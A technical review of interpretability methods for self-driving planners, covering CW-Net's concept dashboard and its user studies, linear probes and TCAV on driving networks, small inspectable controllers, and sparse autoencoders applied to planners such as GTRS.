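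The car kept stopping shortly before a pickup and drop-off zone. The driver assumed that the zone was the reason, but the dashboard showed a high score for "close to another vehicle". The driver took over, moved the car further from some parked vehicles, and switched self-driving back on. The score dropped and the car set off. Across 5,545 data points, a threshold on this score, fitted to the car's speed, also matched when the car stopped and started.

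Moving the car tested the driver's guess, and the result counts against it. But the move also changed the car's position on the road and the paths open to it, so the test doesn't isolate closeness as the cause. The car's concept model had learned the shorter list, which doesn't include pickup zones, so the dashboard could not have confirmed the driver's guess even if the guess had been right.

A bigger problem is that the concept classifier had no influence on the driving in this case. Instead of the design described above, the team used an alternative in which the old layer R still chose the path and the classifier ran alongside it. The score for closeness could therefore go up and down with the car's stops, but it could not have caused any of them. The methods section of the *Nature* paper confirms this setup and acknowledges that such explanations may be less faithful.

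The driver blamed the traffic cone for the repeated stops mentioned earlier, but the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before each stop, although no vehicle was there. The runs with and without the cone were very similar. After the team aligned them in time, the distance was 7.37 between the concept curves and 1.6 between the speed curves, compared with an average of more than 200 for randomly chosen events. Across all the driving data, 50 spikes of this concept above 0.5 tended to coincide with a drop in speed.

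This is the best of the three cases because the concept scores did feed R′ and removing the cone cleanly ruled it out as the cause. But that doesn't establish that the stopped-vehicle score was responsible. Something else at that spot, such as a map error or a false detection, could have raised the score and separately made the car stop. The preprint shows why this matters with a fourth case, which the *Nature* paper omits, where the car stopped because of the trajectory generator G rather than the stopped-vehicle concept.

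The team then tested whether the car would stop for a cyclist. It always did, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout. The driver had been told to switch on self-driving at whatever speed felt safe and, after noticing the low score, did so at lower speeds in a second round of 23 tests.

The team later found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the planner to receive data about cyclists, and it chose paths that would have hit one. A backup system that brakes when a collision is imminent had stopped the car each time. The driver was right to be cautious, but anyone watching from outside would have concluded that the planner handled cyclists well. I can't think of a better argument for looking inside a planner, although the dashboard only gave the team a reason to investigate, and they found the cause by checking the planner's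 inputs and chosen paths.

### Tests with other people

A track test with a few drivers can't show that the explanations would help people in general. The preprint reports an online study with 120 participants, and the *Nature* paper reports two others. The numbers below come from those two.

In one, nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public watched replays of the three track cases. They chose between two possible reasons for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if, for instance, the cone were gone. They also rated their confidence and explained their prediction in writing. Then they watched the same video with the concept scores added and answered again. Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 members of the public improved. People who got better at explaining the car's behaviour also tended to get better at predicting it, and the link was statistically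 significant in both groups.

Those proportions are high, but it was fairly easy to count as improved. A person qualified by switching to the right reason, becoming more confident in it, or becoming less confident in the wrong one. There was also no comparison group. Everyone answered the same question twice, with a strong hint in between, and some would probably have changed their answer to match any hint. The written answers shifted similarly towards the correct reason, as judged by the language model GPT-5.

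The other study had a comparison group and is more convincing. Of the 99 participants who passed attention checks, 51 saw concept scores with each video and 48 saw the car's speed and steering. The study used six videos of surprising events and six of ordinary driving. After each video, the screen went black and participants answered six two-choice questions. Four were about perception (what information the car was using), one about comprehension (why it did what it did) and one about projection (what it would do if the situation changed). The table shows the difference between the groups in standard deviations. A positive number means the group with concept scores did better.

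| Type of question | Surprising events | Ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Comprehension | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| Projection | 0.61 | −0.14 |

For surprising events, all three differences are statistically significant. The projection result matters most for safety. Its effect size of 0.61 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the concepts would outscore a randomly chosen person who didn't about two times in three. The perception result is less impressive than it looks, because the concept scores, unlike speed and steering, show people something about what the car registers.

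It is too early to say that the explanations do no harm in ordinary driving. Kenny and colleagues conclude that they did no significant harm there, since none of the differences passed a threshold tightened to allow for running several tests. But with groups of this size, a gap as large as the −0.51 would arise by chance only about once in 80 tries. It may turn out to be noise, but if it is real it matters, because most driving is ordinary and the gap is half as large as the benefit for surprising events.

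The videos came from public roads in Las Vegas. For safety, a driver controlled the car by hand the whole time while CW-Net ran in the background, so the concept scores that participants saw had not caused any of the movements they were asked about. The team picked moments where the human driving resembled the planner's odd behaviour on the private track. No cyclists appeared in more than three hours of driving, so the team used videos with pedestrians instead. The study shows that people can read the scores and use them to answer questions about a car, but these videos can't show whether the scores gave the true reason for a decision.

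Neither study shows that anyone would step in sooner. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that nobody has established whether CW-Net reduces crashes. It also cites the team's project page, which describes CW-Net as a proof of concept tested with one type of planner and says drivers needed time to make sense of the probabilities.

### What 100 alerts are worth

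The team held back 5% of the labelled data to test how well C recognises its concepts. Averaged over both lists, precision (the share of alerts that are right) was 23% and recall (the share of real cases that trigger an alert) was 77%. Both the preprint and the *Nature* version give these figures.

Out of 100 alerts on a dashboard like this, about 23 would be correct and 77 would be false. With recall of 77%, those 23 would come from about 30 real cases, and the dashboard would miss the other seven.

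The averages hide large differences between concepts. "Slow" scores 0.82 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while "close to cyclist" is near zero. The two concepts behind the parked-car and cone cases are also weak. According to the preprint's figures, about 12% of all held-out scenes involved approaching a stopped vehicle, compared with 20% of the scenes that triggered an alert for it, so the alert carries some information, but not much. For "close to another vehicle" the figures are about 7% and 10%.

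MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* says the system can identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings because its training set was large. These figures don't support that. Kenny and colleagues do offer some evidence of reliability: the spread of concept scores on Las Vegas streets was much the same as on the private track, a year earlier and with a different car and different software. But traffic on a busy street differs from traffic on a test track. If a score measured closeness to pedestrians or other vehicles, its spread would probably change, so the similarity could be evidence against reliability.

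### Whether the concepts really decide

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because R′ receives only the concept scores. Kenny told MIT News that this provides "certain guarantees". Tomov goes further, writing that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it and the car can report which one.

The guarantee covers only R′, which can't use anything outside those eight or ten numbers. It doesn't cover G, Lab2Car or the backup brakes, all of which can stop a car. Of the four stops in the two versions of the study, only the one at the cone fits Tomov's description. The concepts had no influence at the parked cars, the backup system braked at the cyclist, and the generator was responsible for the stop in the preprint's extra case.

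Even for R′, the guarantee covers the concepts' numerical values, not whether those values match the concepts' names. The values may also carry other information, a problem called leakage, and there are good reasons to suspect it here. The clearest is that the concepts are wrong most of the time, yet the driving hardly changed. Four out of five stopped-vehicle alerts are false, which should have done visible damage if R′ relied only on the named concepts, but the preprint reports a ranking accuracy of 94 to 95%.

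Another reason is that the planner has 146 paths to rank, and many of them would tie if C gave only clean answers on the shorter list. Three options for direction, two for speed, and yes or no for each of three other concepts make only 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations.

The labels make this worse because they describe types of scenario, such as turning left or approaching a stopped vehicle. If every candidate path in a scene gets the same labels, as these definitions suggest, a perfect classifier would give all 146 paths identical scores, and R′ could not choose between them. The planner can then drive only because C's scores differ between paths in ways the labels don't account for. Training encourages these differences because C and R′ learn together, and C can reduce L_trajectory by encoding any information that helps R′ pick the old planner's path.

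The concept names may still describe what drives R′'s choices. R′ could be choosing a path that ends in a halt whenever the stopped-vehicle score is high. The concept would then have caused the stop at the cone, even if finer details in the scores determined exactly which halting path R′ chose. A simple test would be to set the stopped-vehicle score to zero for all 146 paths in the recording, run R′ again and see whether it still picks a path that stops. Koh and colleagues made corrections of this kind a standard part of testing a concept bottleneck. The *Nature* paper doesn't report one for CW-Net.

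The dashboard shows how high each concept is for the winning path, but not whether the concept helped that path score better than the 145 others. A concept at 90% might have raised the path's score, lowered it, or made no difference. In GTRS, for example, the component for left-turn markings was highly active but counted against the winning path.

Kenny and colleagues expect the accuracy problem to shrink with better planners, because larger and better-trained networks tend to separate more concepts without being trained to. The evidence they cite comes largely from language models. Their expectation is reasonable, but nobody has yet tested it by adding CW-Net to a stronger planner.

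They also reply that low accuracy can be useful. If C can't distinguish red lights from green ones, perhaps the planner can't either, which might be why the car goes when it should stop. This is plausible, and the cyclist case looks like an example. But it makes the explanations hard to prove wrong, because a score counts as a success if it matches the street and as evidence of a flaw in the planner if it doesn't. The planner could also be fine and C a poor classifier, and the accuracy figures alone can't rule that out.

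The cyclist score shows how hard it is to tell these apart. A reading below 1% beside a cyclist is equally consistent with a planner that has no information about cyclists and a classifier that never learned to find that information. The preprint reports only 21% accuracy for the concept on held-out scenes. Since few scenes contain a cyclist, most of the errors must be false alarms. The classifier therefore gave false positives in most scenes without a cyclist, yet missed a real one on the track, so its score doesn't detect cyclists in either setting. On another track or after another round of training, it might have read 90% beside the cyclist and reassured the driver when the planner was about to hit someone.

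The finding that the planner received no cyclist data settled the question. Most gaps will be harder to confirm. If the data does reach the planner, an engineer has to find out whether the activations zᵢ still contain information about the cyclist after processing. C is poorly suited to this because it also has to help R′ copy the old planner. A separate classifier, trained on the same activations only to recognise cyclists, would give a clearer answer.

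## Finding concept directions in a trained controller with probes

A linear probe, which is a separate classifier, could have helped explain CW-Net's low cyclist score. To build one, researchers run a trained controller on labelled scenes, record the activations at one layer and train a simple classifier to recognise a single concept from them. The controller's weights stay fixed, so its driving doesn't change. If the probe works on new scenes, the activations carry information about the concept, but the controller may not use it.

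### A direction for red lights

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a layer has only two activations, a₁ and a₂, and an engineer records six scenes (the numbers are invented):

| Scene | a₁ | a₂ | 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 4 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Red light | 5 | 5 | 7.0 |
| Red light | 6 | 7 | 9.2 |
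| No red light | 1 | 2 | 2.2 |
| No red light | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| No red light | 3 | 3 | 4.2 |

The red-light scenes average (5, 6) and the others average (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, v = (0.6, 0.8). The last column shows how far each scene lies along v. The midpoint between the two groups' averages along v is 5.3, and a threshold there classifies all six scenes correctly. A new scene with activations of (4, 4) would score 5.6, so the probe would classify it as a red-light scene.

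*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) calls such a direction a concept activation vector. The method is to train a linear classifier to separate examples of the concept from random examples, then take the direction perpendicular to the boundary. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes both this method and the simpler one of subtracting one average from the other, as above.

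Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept activation vectors* that the direction a probe finds can depend strongly on which examples without the concept are used to train it, a rather arbitrary choice. If an engineer compared red lights with scenes from an empty motorway, the probe might learn to recognise junctions instead of red lights. Green lights at the same junctions would make a better comparison.

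### The slope along the direction

The sensitivity score measures how much the output changes when the activations move a little way along v. If f is the rest of the network, which turns the activations a into a score for a braking path, the sensitivity is the slope

S = ∇f(a) · v

Here ∇f(a) lists how quickly the braking score changes with each activation. Imagine two controllers that produce exactly the activations in the table but use them differently:

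| Braking score | Slope along v |
|---|---|
| 0.2a₁ + 0.1a₂ | 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.20 |
| 0.4a₁ − 0.3a₂ | 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0 |

The probe recognises red lights equally well in both controllers. In the first controller, one step along the red-light direction raises the braking score by 0.20. In the second, the same step has no effect, and the average braking score is 0.2 with or without a red light.

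In a real network, the slope differs from scene to scene. The TCAV score, described in *Explaining Explainability* (2024), is the fraction of a class's inputs for which the slope is positive. If the red-light slope were positive in 80 of 100 scenes where a car brakes, the score would be 0.8. The score counts a tiny positive slope the same as a large one. According to *α-TCAV* (2026), this all-or-nothing count can make the score vary widely, and averaging over several concept vectors takes more computation and gives underconfident scores.

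The direction itself may also be wrong for this purpose. A classifier only has to separate the examples, so it may give weight to activations that help cancel noise, even if they don't change with the concept. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) tested this on artificial birds for which the correct sensitivity was known. For the concept "wing", noise in the classifier's direction made one network's sensitivity negative when it should have been positive. Directions based on how the activations change with the concept gave the correct sign.

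### Speed and turning in motion forecasts

Planners need forecasts of where road users will go. In *Words in Motion*, an early application of these ideas to driving, Taş and Wagner (2024) studied three networks that make such forecasts: Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR. They sorted recorded movements into classes such as low speed (under 25 km/h), high speed (over 50 km/h), turning left and decelerating. They then trained probes to recognise these classes from the networks' activations.

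On Waymo's public recordings, the probes for one network were about 95% accurate for speed and 80% accurate for direction. These results are less surprising than they sound, because the networks receive each road user's past speed and position as inputs. The team also changed the activations, and the results of doing so are more informative.

To make a control vector for speed, Taş and Wagner subtracted the network's activations for slow road users from those for fast ones and extracted the main direction of the differences. They multiplied this vector by a chosen strength and added it to the activations before the network completed its forecast. After they refined the vector with a sparse autoencoder, a strength of −50 reduced the forecast speed by roughly 50%, and the change in speed stayed close to proportional to the strength. In one scene, raising the speed also changed the forecast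 route so that it still fitted the lanes.

The team also halved the future speeds in the test recordings, which made the network's forecasts too fast. Adding the vector with a strength of −50 cut the average position error of the best forecast from 3.27 to 1.17, and the share of forecasts that missed badly from 58% to 24%. This confirms that the vector controls speed. However, the team could choose a matching strength because they knew the size of the shift, which a car in unfamiliar traffic would have to estimate.

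The vectors' effects are clearer than whether each vector isolates the concept it is named after. The speed and acceleration vectors were only 11.5 degrees apart, and the vector from pedestrian to vehicle was within 11 degrees of both. In a space of 128 activations, two random directions would usually be close to 90 degrees apart. Taş and Wagner expected the overlap because all three vectors lead to faster movement. But it means that adding the speed vector also shifts the activations passed to the rest of the network toward those for a vehicle. Turning was also hard to isolate. When they applied the left-turn vector to a car already turning left, the car sped up, and a strong push toward a right turn made it stand still.

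### Other vehicles and approaching failures

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether driving networks anticipate where other vehicles will go. One controller learned by copying recorded drivers and another by trial and error in a simulator. A third network, SMART, forecasts the movements of several vehicles at once. The team divided the area around the car into 64 squares, each 12.5 metres wide, and trained probes to identify the square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later.

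The probes did better on the networks' activations than on their raw inputs, so the networks had made the information easier to extract. But the copying controller's average F1 stayed below 0.10. With more training data, the two controllers got better at ignoring distant vehicles, but they still didn't clearly distinguish nearby vehicles that were approaching from ones moving away.

In drives that ended in a collision, the probe signal near the car became strong only in the last second or so. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the controllers registered the danger too late to avoid it. The data fit that conclusion, but collision drives can't show how early a controller registers the vehicles it avoids.

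The team then added the direction for a different future position to one other vehicle's activations, and used a second probe later in the network to read the car's own plan. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the copying controller, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error controller and 40 of 64 for SMART. Most cases tested whether the plan reacted to a vehicle moved into the car's path. Only 34 tested whether correcting a wrong prediction improved the plan, so there is less evidence for that claim. The experiment also relies on probes both to make the change and to measure its effect, and a change in the second probe's reading isn't the same as the car steering away.

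*Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses probes as an alarm for failures in the next two seconds, where a failure is a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from the route. It studies three end-to-end models, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, driving 220 routes in closed-loop simulation. The alarm scores activations about other road users, the car itself and the map along separate directions, then combines the scores so that a few high ones stand out.

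The DriveTransformer probe scored a moment shortly before a failure higher than an ordinary moment about 83% of the time. The best rival method, which looks for sudden changes in the car's plans and controls, did so 72% of the time. When at most 5% of ordinary moments triggered a false alarm, both methods caught about 50% of DriveTransformer's failures. For UniAD, the probe caught 73% and the rival 57%. The probes also worked on new routes without retraining.

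The alarm relies heavily on what the car is doing. When the team removed the activations about the car from DriveTransformer's alarm, the share of failures it caught on new routes fell from 68% to 41%. Removing the map activations made almost no difference. The alarm may therefore be responding partly to high speed or sharp manoeuvres, which an engineer could detect without looking inside the network. Liang and colleagues describe their scores as associations with failures and say establishing causes would require interventions.

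### Controllers small enough to inspect

Another approach is to make the decision-making part of the controller so small that researchers can examine every neuron. *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018) adapted a worm's reflex circuit to tasks including parking. In the circuit for balancing a pendulum, two command neurons worked against each other, much as they do when the worm moves forwards or backwards.

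Later neural circuit policies for driving use an ordinary image network followed by as few as 19 sparsely connected neurons that set the steering. *Exploring Latent Pathways* (Bairouk, Maras and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier analysis that found individual neurons specialising in driving straight or turning. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) plotted one neuron's response against the car's heading and its distance from the lane centre, and found that the neuron provided finer control when the car was to the right of the centre. This describes the neuron more precisely than most concept labels would, but it covers only lane following.

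*Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (2026) compared several kinds of small network on lane keeping in closed-loop simulation. It treated a neuron as more interpretable if its activity followed the shape of the road, and found the smoothest match in "liquid" neurons, the type used in neural circuit policies. But a car that stays in its lane must steer with the road, so any neuron that controls the steering will tend to match the road's shape. The match alone doesn't show whether the neuron encodes the bend, the car's position or the steering command.

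A small steering network still depends on the image network that feeds it, which may be hard to interpret. Bairouk and colleagues replaced the image network with a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into 32 variables and learns to rebuild the image from them. The steering network receives these variables as input. To find out what a variable encodes, the software rebuilds the image twice, once with the variable raised by two standard deviations and once with it lowered by two. It then subtracts one image from the other and uses a separate network to label the areas that differ most, such as a road edge or a vehicle.

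The software also passes both altered versions to the steering network and calculates an impact score for variable j:

Iⱼ = ( |y⁻ − y⁰| + |y⁺ − y⁰| + |y⁺ − y⁻| ) / 3

Here y⁰ is the original steering command, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the commands after raising and lowering the variable. If the command changes from 1.0 to 1.3 in one direction and to 0.8 in the other, the score is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.33. A variable that doesn't affect steering scores zero, even if it shows up clearly in the rebuilt image. This is an advantage over a probe, which measures only whether the information is present.

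In the 10% of images with the largest steering errors, impact scores ranged from 0.1 to 2.5, and variable 2 stood out. In the 10% with the smallest errors, scores stayed below 0.5. Bairouk and colleagues suggest using high scores to find difficult images for further training. The labels are rougher than the scores, since a change in road pixels could come from a bend, a shadow or a different position in the lane. The design may also reduce accuracy. Its average error on unseen recordings was 4.67, compared with 3.22 when the same 19 neurons followed an ordinary image network, but both figures varied so much between recordings that part of the gap could be due to chance.

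### When the information is there but unused

The main objection to probes is that they can find information the controller never uses, as in the invented controller with a slope of zero. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) report a real example in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*. They tested six small vision-language models, which answer questions about images and which some developers are building into driving systems. They used a simulator to make images that differed in only one respect, such as which of a truck's indicators was on.

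At five metres, two models did no better than guessing when asked to name the correct indicator, even though the information was present at the end of both networks. InternVL3.5 was right 50% of the time, while a probe on its last layer was right 99.9% of the time. DriveFusionQA, a model tuned for driving, also scored 50%, while its probe reached 89%.

A failed probe can also mislead, because averaging the activations before probing can remove information the network has. *FastCAV* (2025) interprets poor separation in the usual way, as a sign that the network hasn't sufficiently learned the concept. But Theodoridis and colleagues first averaged the activations over the whole image, and in the models' image-processing layers this hid which indicator was on. When they averaged the left and right halves separately, probes on two of the models recovered much of the information. If a probe for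 cyclists failed on a planner's activations, an engineer would have to rule out this kind of loss before concluding that the planner had missed them.

The simplest way to make a probe's success more convincing is to test the probe on drives, routes or towns that were not used to train it. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a probe that has memorised a street can score well on other frames from it. Liang and colleagues kept their training and test routes separate. Theodoridis and colleagues tested their probes in a different simulated town and on real street images. On the real images, the probes detected pedestrians with 82% to 98% accuracy.

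Training a probe on random labels tests how much it can memorise. The planner from Gagvani and colleagues has 384 activations, and a linear classifier with that many inputs can perfectly separate almost any 385 scenes, even if their labels are random. A researcher could give each street a random label and train a probe to predict it. If that probe were as accurate on new frames from the same streets as a probe for red lights, the red-light result would be little evidence that the controller represents red lights. Liang and colleagues mention this kind of control in language-model research, but none of the four driving probe studies includes it in its main results.

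| Study | Data for testing | Other check on the probe | Test of influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taş and Wagner | Validation recordings | Angles between directions | Changed activations and measured forecast speed |
| Jeon and colleagues | Validation scenes | Same kind of probe on raw inputs | Changed activations and read the plan with a probe |
| Theodoridis and colleagues | New town, some real images | Images differing in one concept | Changed activations and compared descriptions |
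| Liang and colleagues | New routes | Rival warning methods | None |

Held-out drives and random labels help show that the information is present, but only the tests in the last column address whether it affects the output, and even these have limits. Adding the indicator direction changed InternVL3.5's description in 26 of 31 usable cases, although its answers to direct questions about the indicator had been guesses. The prompts were different, but this suggests that a direction can influence a network when researchers push along it and still do little in normal use. Conversely, pushing along the probe's direction changed DriveFusionQA's pedestrian count in only three of 38 descriptions, although the model counted pedestrians correctly 83% of the time. The team had not searched thoroughly for the best place or strength to push.

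The matching control for a sensitivity score is to build vectors from random groups of images and check that the real concept's score differs clearly from theirs. None of the four driving studies calculates such a score, but those that change activations could compare their results with the effects of random changes of the same size. Some of the changed plans that Jeon and colleagues found might come from disturbing the network in any way, rather than from the new position of the other vehicle. This explanation is less plausible for Taş and Wagner's speed vector, because a random disturbance would be unlikely to slow the forecast in proportion to its strength.

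## Splitting a planner's activations into features with sparse autoencoders

Researchers can only train a probe for a concept they have thought of and labelled. If a planner relies on the colour of the car ahead, probably nobody has trained a probe that would reveal it. A sparse autoencoder learns recurring patterns, called features, from the activations without labels, and people then work out what each feature responds to. Two teams applied the method to driving planners in 2026.

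### Why a single activation can be hard to read

The scenes where a single activation is high often seem unrelated. The usual explanation is that a network learns more concepts than a layer has activations. It can do this by giving each concept its own direction, so that every activation helps to encode several concepts. Researchers call this superposition, and it works as long as few of the concepts occur at once.

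Recent work on language models suggests that neurons mix meanings less than many researchers thought. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that certain neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, re-examined a standard example of mixed meanings, an image-model neuron that responds to both fox faces and the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata concluded that the neuron detects pointy things, because it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. Cammarata estimates that about 70% of 500 sampled neurons in an early language model have one main meaning. For a newer model the estimate is about 90%, counting each neuron's positive and negative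 activations separately, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that naming neurons can guarantee a complete picture, because neurons may do something different in combination.

Neither driving team tested whether its features are easier to name than the planner's own activations. Most of the evidence for using an autoencoder on a planner therefore comes from other kinds of network.

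### From activations to features and back

A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations x and rewrites it in three steps. The encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present. The top-k rule keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, which should come close to the original activations:

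z = ReLU( TopK( W_enc x ) )

x̂ = W_dec z

ReLU replaces any negative strength with zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both sets of weights to make the reconstruction error small, averaged over many scenes, while the planner's own weights stay fixed:

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

Without the top-k rule, the autoencoder could use a little of every feature in every scene, and the features would be no easier to read than the activations. Older designs discourage this by penalizing the features' total strength. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) traces the top-k approach to a 2013 method for images.

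Suppose a layer has two activations and the autoencoder has learned three features. Their directions are (0.6, 0.8) for a red light, as in the earlier probe example, (0.8, −0.6) for a stopped vehicle, and (−1, 0) for a left turn. The encoder uses the same directions, and k is 2. The numbers are invented, and so are the names, since a real autoencoder produces an unlabelled list of features.

| Scene | Activations x | Strengths before top-k (light, vehicle, turn) | Strengths kept | Reconstruction | Squared error |
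|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | (3, 4) | 5, 0, −3 | 5, 0, 0 | (3, 4) | 0 |
| Red light, stopped vehicle | (5.4, 2.2) | 5, 3, −5.4 | 5, 3, 0 | (5.4, 2.2) | 0 |
| Left turn | (−5, 0) | −3, −4, 5 | 0, 0, 5 | (−5, 0) | 0 |
| Red light, left turn | (−2, 4) | 2, −4, 2 | 2, 0, 2 | (−0.8, 1.6) | 7.2 |

The first activation is hard to read on its own, because a red light and a stopped vehicle both raise it and a left turn lowers it. The features separate these causes in the first three scenes. In the fourth, the directions for the red light and the left turn partly cancel. Each concept was present at strength 5, but the encoder gives each a strength of only 2. Three directions can't all be at right angles to each other in two dimensions, so some combinations will interfere.

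With k at 1, the autoencoder would drop the stopped vehicle from the second scene, leaving a squared error of 9. If k is too large, features no longer have to represent distinct things.

Some features are never among the top k, so the reconstruction error doesn't train them. Both driving teams added a loss term to revive these dead features. Gagvani and colleagues, for example, train the inactive features to reconstruct what the active ones missed, and give this term a weight of 1/32.

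### Where the two teams looked

In July 2026 Motzkus and Bernhard decomposed the activations of two planners, GTRS and iPAD, using scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded driving. iPAD starts with a small set of candidate paths and refines them repeatedly before scoring them. The team wanted a layer that summarises the whole scene, determines the scores and is not too large, so they chose the one directly before the scoring heads. This layer has a separate list of activations for each candidate path, so the same feature can be strong for a path that runs towards the car ahead and weak for one that turns away.

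Gagvani and colleagues followed in October with their own single-camera planner. They trained it on 250,000 samples from a public Waymo dataset that concentrates on rare situations such as roadworks and complicated junctions. The planner has four processing blocks, and they trained an autoencoder on the output of each, using all 415,663 training samples. They mostly analyzed the last block's output, the 384 activations from which the planner proposes its paths.

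Here, each scene has one list of activations, which affects both which paths the planner proposes and how it scores them. The features from GTRS are taken after the candidate paths exist, so they can explain why one path scored higher than another but not why a better path was missing.

Both teams used short lists of features. Gagvani and colleagues used 384 features for 384 activations, with k at 24. Motzkus and Bernhard settled on 256 features with k at 64, and they give 256 as a suitable number of activations for the layer. If a layer encodes more concepts than it has activations, as superposition implies, a list with no more features than activations can't have an entry for each concept.

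A practical reason to keep the list short is that a longer one may mostly add dead features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found this in robot models that take instructions in language. They suggest that short lists suffice because robot datasets are much smaller than those for language models. Driving datasets contain many frames, but frames from the same drive look alike.

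### Comparing types and sizes

Motzkus and Bernhard tried several autoencoder designs on GTRS, including the plain top-k type described above. A Matryoshka autoencoder must also reconstruct the activations from only the first part of its feature list. This pushes general features to the front and specific ones to the back. In an archetypal autoencoder, each direction must be a weighted average of activations from real scenes, which ties the features to typical examples.

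The table gives some of their results. "Variance recovered" is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction preserves. The next column, discussed below, measures how well single features match the car's speed, acceleration and route command. The driving score combines measures such as collisions, staying on the road and progress when GTRS runs on the reconstructed activations. Unmodified GTRS scores 0.524.

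| Type | Features | k | Dead features | Variance recovered | Match with speed and route | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 64 | 16 | 7.8% | 96.5% | 0.71 | 0.485 |
| Top-k | 128 | 32 | 8.6% | 98.1% | 0.76 | 0.418 |
| Top-k (chosen) | 256 | 64 | 0% | 99.5% | 0.85 | 0.497 |
| Top-k | 1,024 | 128 | 4.5% | 99.2% | 0.76 | 0.552 |
| Matryoshka | 256 | 64 | 23.8% | 99.0% | 0.62 | 0.494 |
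| Matryoshka | 1,024 | 128 | 16% | 99.6% | 0.79 | 0.524 |
| Archetypal | 1,024 | 128 | 16.3% | 87.3% | 0.53 | 0.151 |

The archetypal type did badly on every measure except dead features. The Matryoshka and top-k types were closer to each other, but the Matryoshka versions had more dead features and matched speed and route less well. Versions with more features generally drove better, but the team accepted slightly worse driving and chose the 256-feature top-k version because it had the clearest features for speed and route.

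The planner did not reliably drive better when the autoencoder recovered more variance. The 128-feature version recovered more than the 64-feature version but scored lower. The largest top-k version scored above unmodified GTRS, even though a reconstruction can't contain information that the original activations lack. Its reconstruction errors may happen to raise the benchmark score, or scores may vary this much by chance. A difference of a few hundredths is therefore little evidence that one autoencoder is better than another.

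Even a very accurate reconstruction can make a robot fail. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations in one layer at a time with their reconstructions and tested the robot models on simulated tasks. At one layer of a model called OpenVLA, the reconstruction recovered 99.9% of the variance, yet the success rate fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 fixed steps, so a small error can make it choose the wrong step, and such errors build up as the robot moves. In many failed runs the robot almost stopped moving and stayed that way. A second model, which outputs continuous movements, still succeeded at least 95% of the time at every layer tested.

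Planners that pick from a fixed list of paths can also switch paths abruptly, since a slight change in two scores can change which path scores highest. High recovered variance is therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has kept what the planner needs. Motzkus and Bernhard report the driving score as well as the variance recovered, while Gagvani and colleagues give no measure of reconstruction quality.

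### Speed, route and memorised drives

GTRS receives the car's speed, acceleration and route command as inputs, so Motzkus and Bernhard expected a good autoencoder to have features for them. In their first test, they found the feature that correlated best with each of these quantities and averaged the results. The chosen version scored 0.85, where 1 would mean that every quantity has a feature that correlates with it perfectly. With 1,024 features, the score was lower because the information was spread over more of them. With 64, there were too few features to separate everything.

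The second test trains probes on the feature strengths and combines three results into one score:

S = 0.5 F + 0.5 R² − 0.2 max(0, a − a₀)

F measures how well a probe identifies the route command on drives it was not trained on, and R² measures how well another probe predicts speed and acceleration. The last term penalises memorising by comparing a, the accuracy of a classifier that tries to tell which recorded scenario a scene came from, with a₀, the accuracy of guessing. If F were 0.95, R² were 0.93 and the classifier beat guessing by 15 percentage points, the score would be 0.475 + 0.465 − 0.03 = 0.91.

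The chosen version scored 0.91, but the penalty is light. With perfect F and R², an autoencoder could still score 0.91 even if the classifier beat guessing by 45 points. The test therefore favours autoencoders that memorise less, but it does not show that the chosen one memorises little.

Memorising is a risk here because NAVSIM includes several scenes from the same drive and some from the same place on different dates. A feature could respond to only one street, yet its strongest examples could make it look like a feature for parked vans or wet roads. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that the archetypal type was most affected, because near-identical scenes form the clusters it builds its features from.

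An earlier study of forecasting found a feature like that. *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?* (Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) decomposed a small version of the forecasting network Wayformer. The autoencoder had 49,152 features, of which 26,999 were ever active. Replacing the network's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction moved the leading forecast by 26 centimetres on average, compared with an average forecasting error of 135 centimetres. One feature responded to left turns, another probably to slight right turns, and a third probably to dense traffic with pedestrians on the pavement. A fourth appeared specific to a single recorded scenario.

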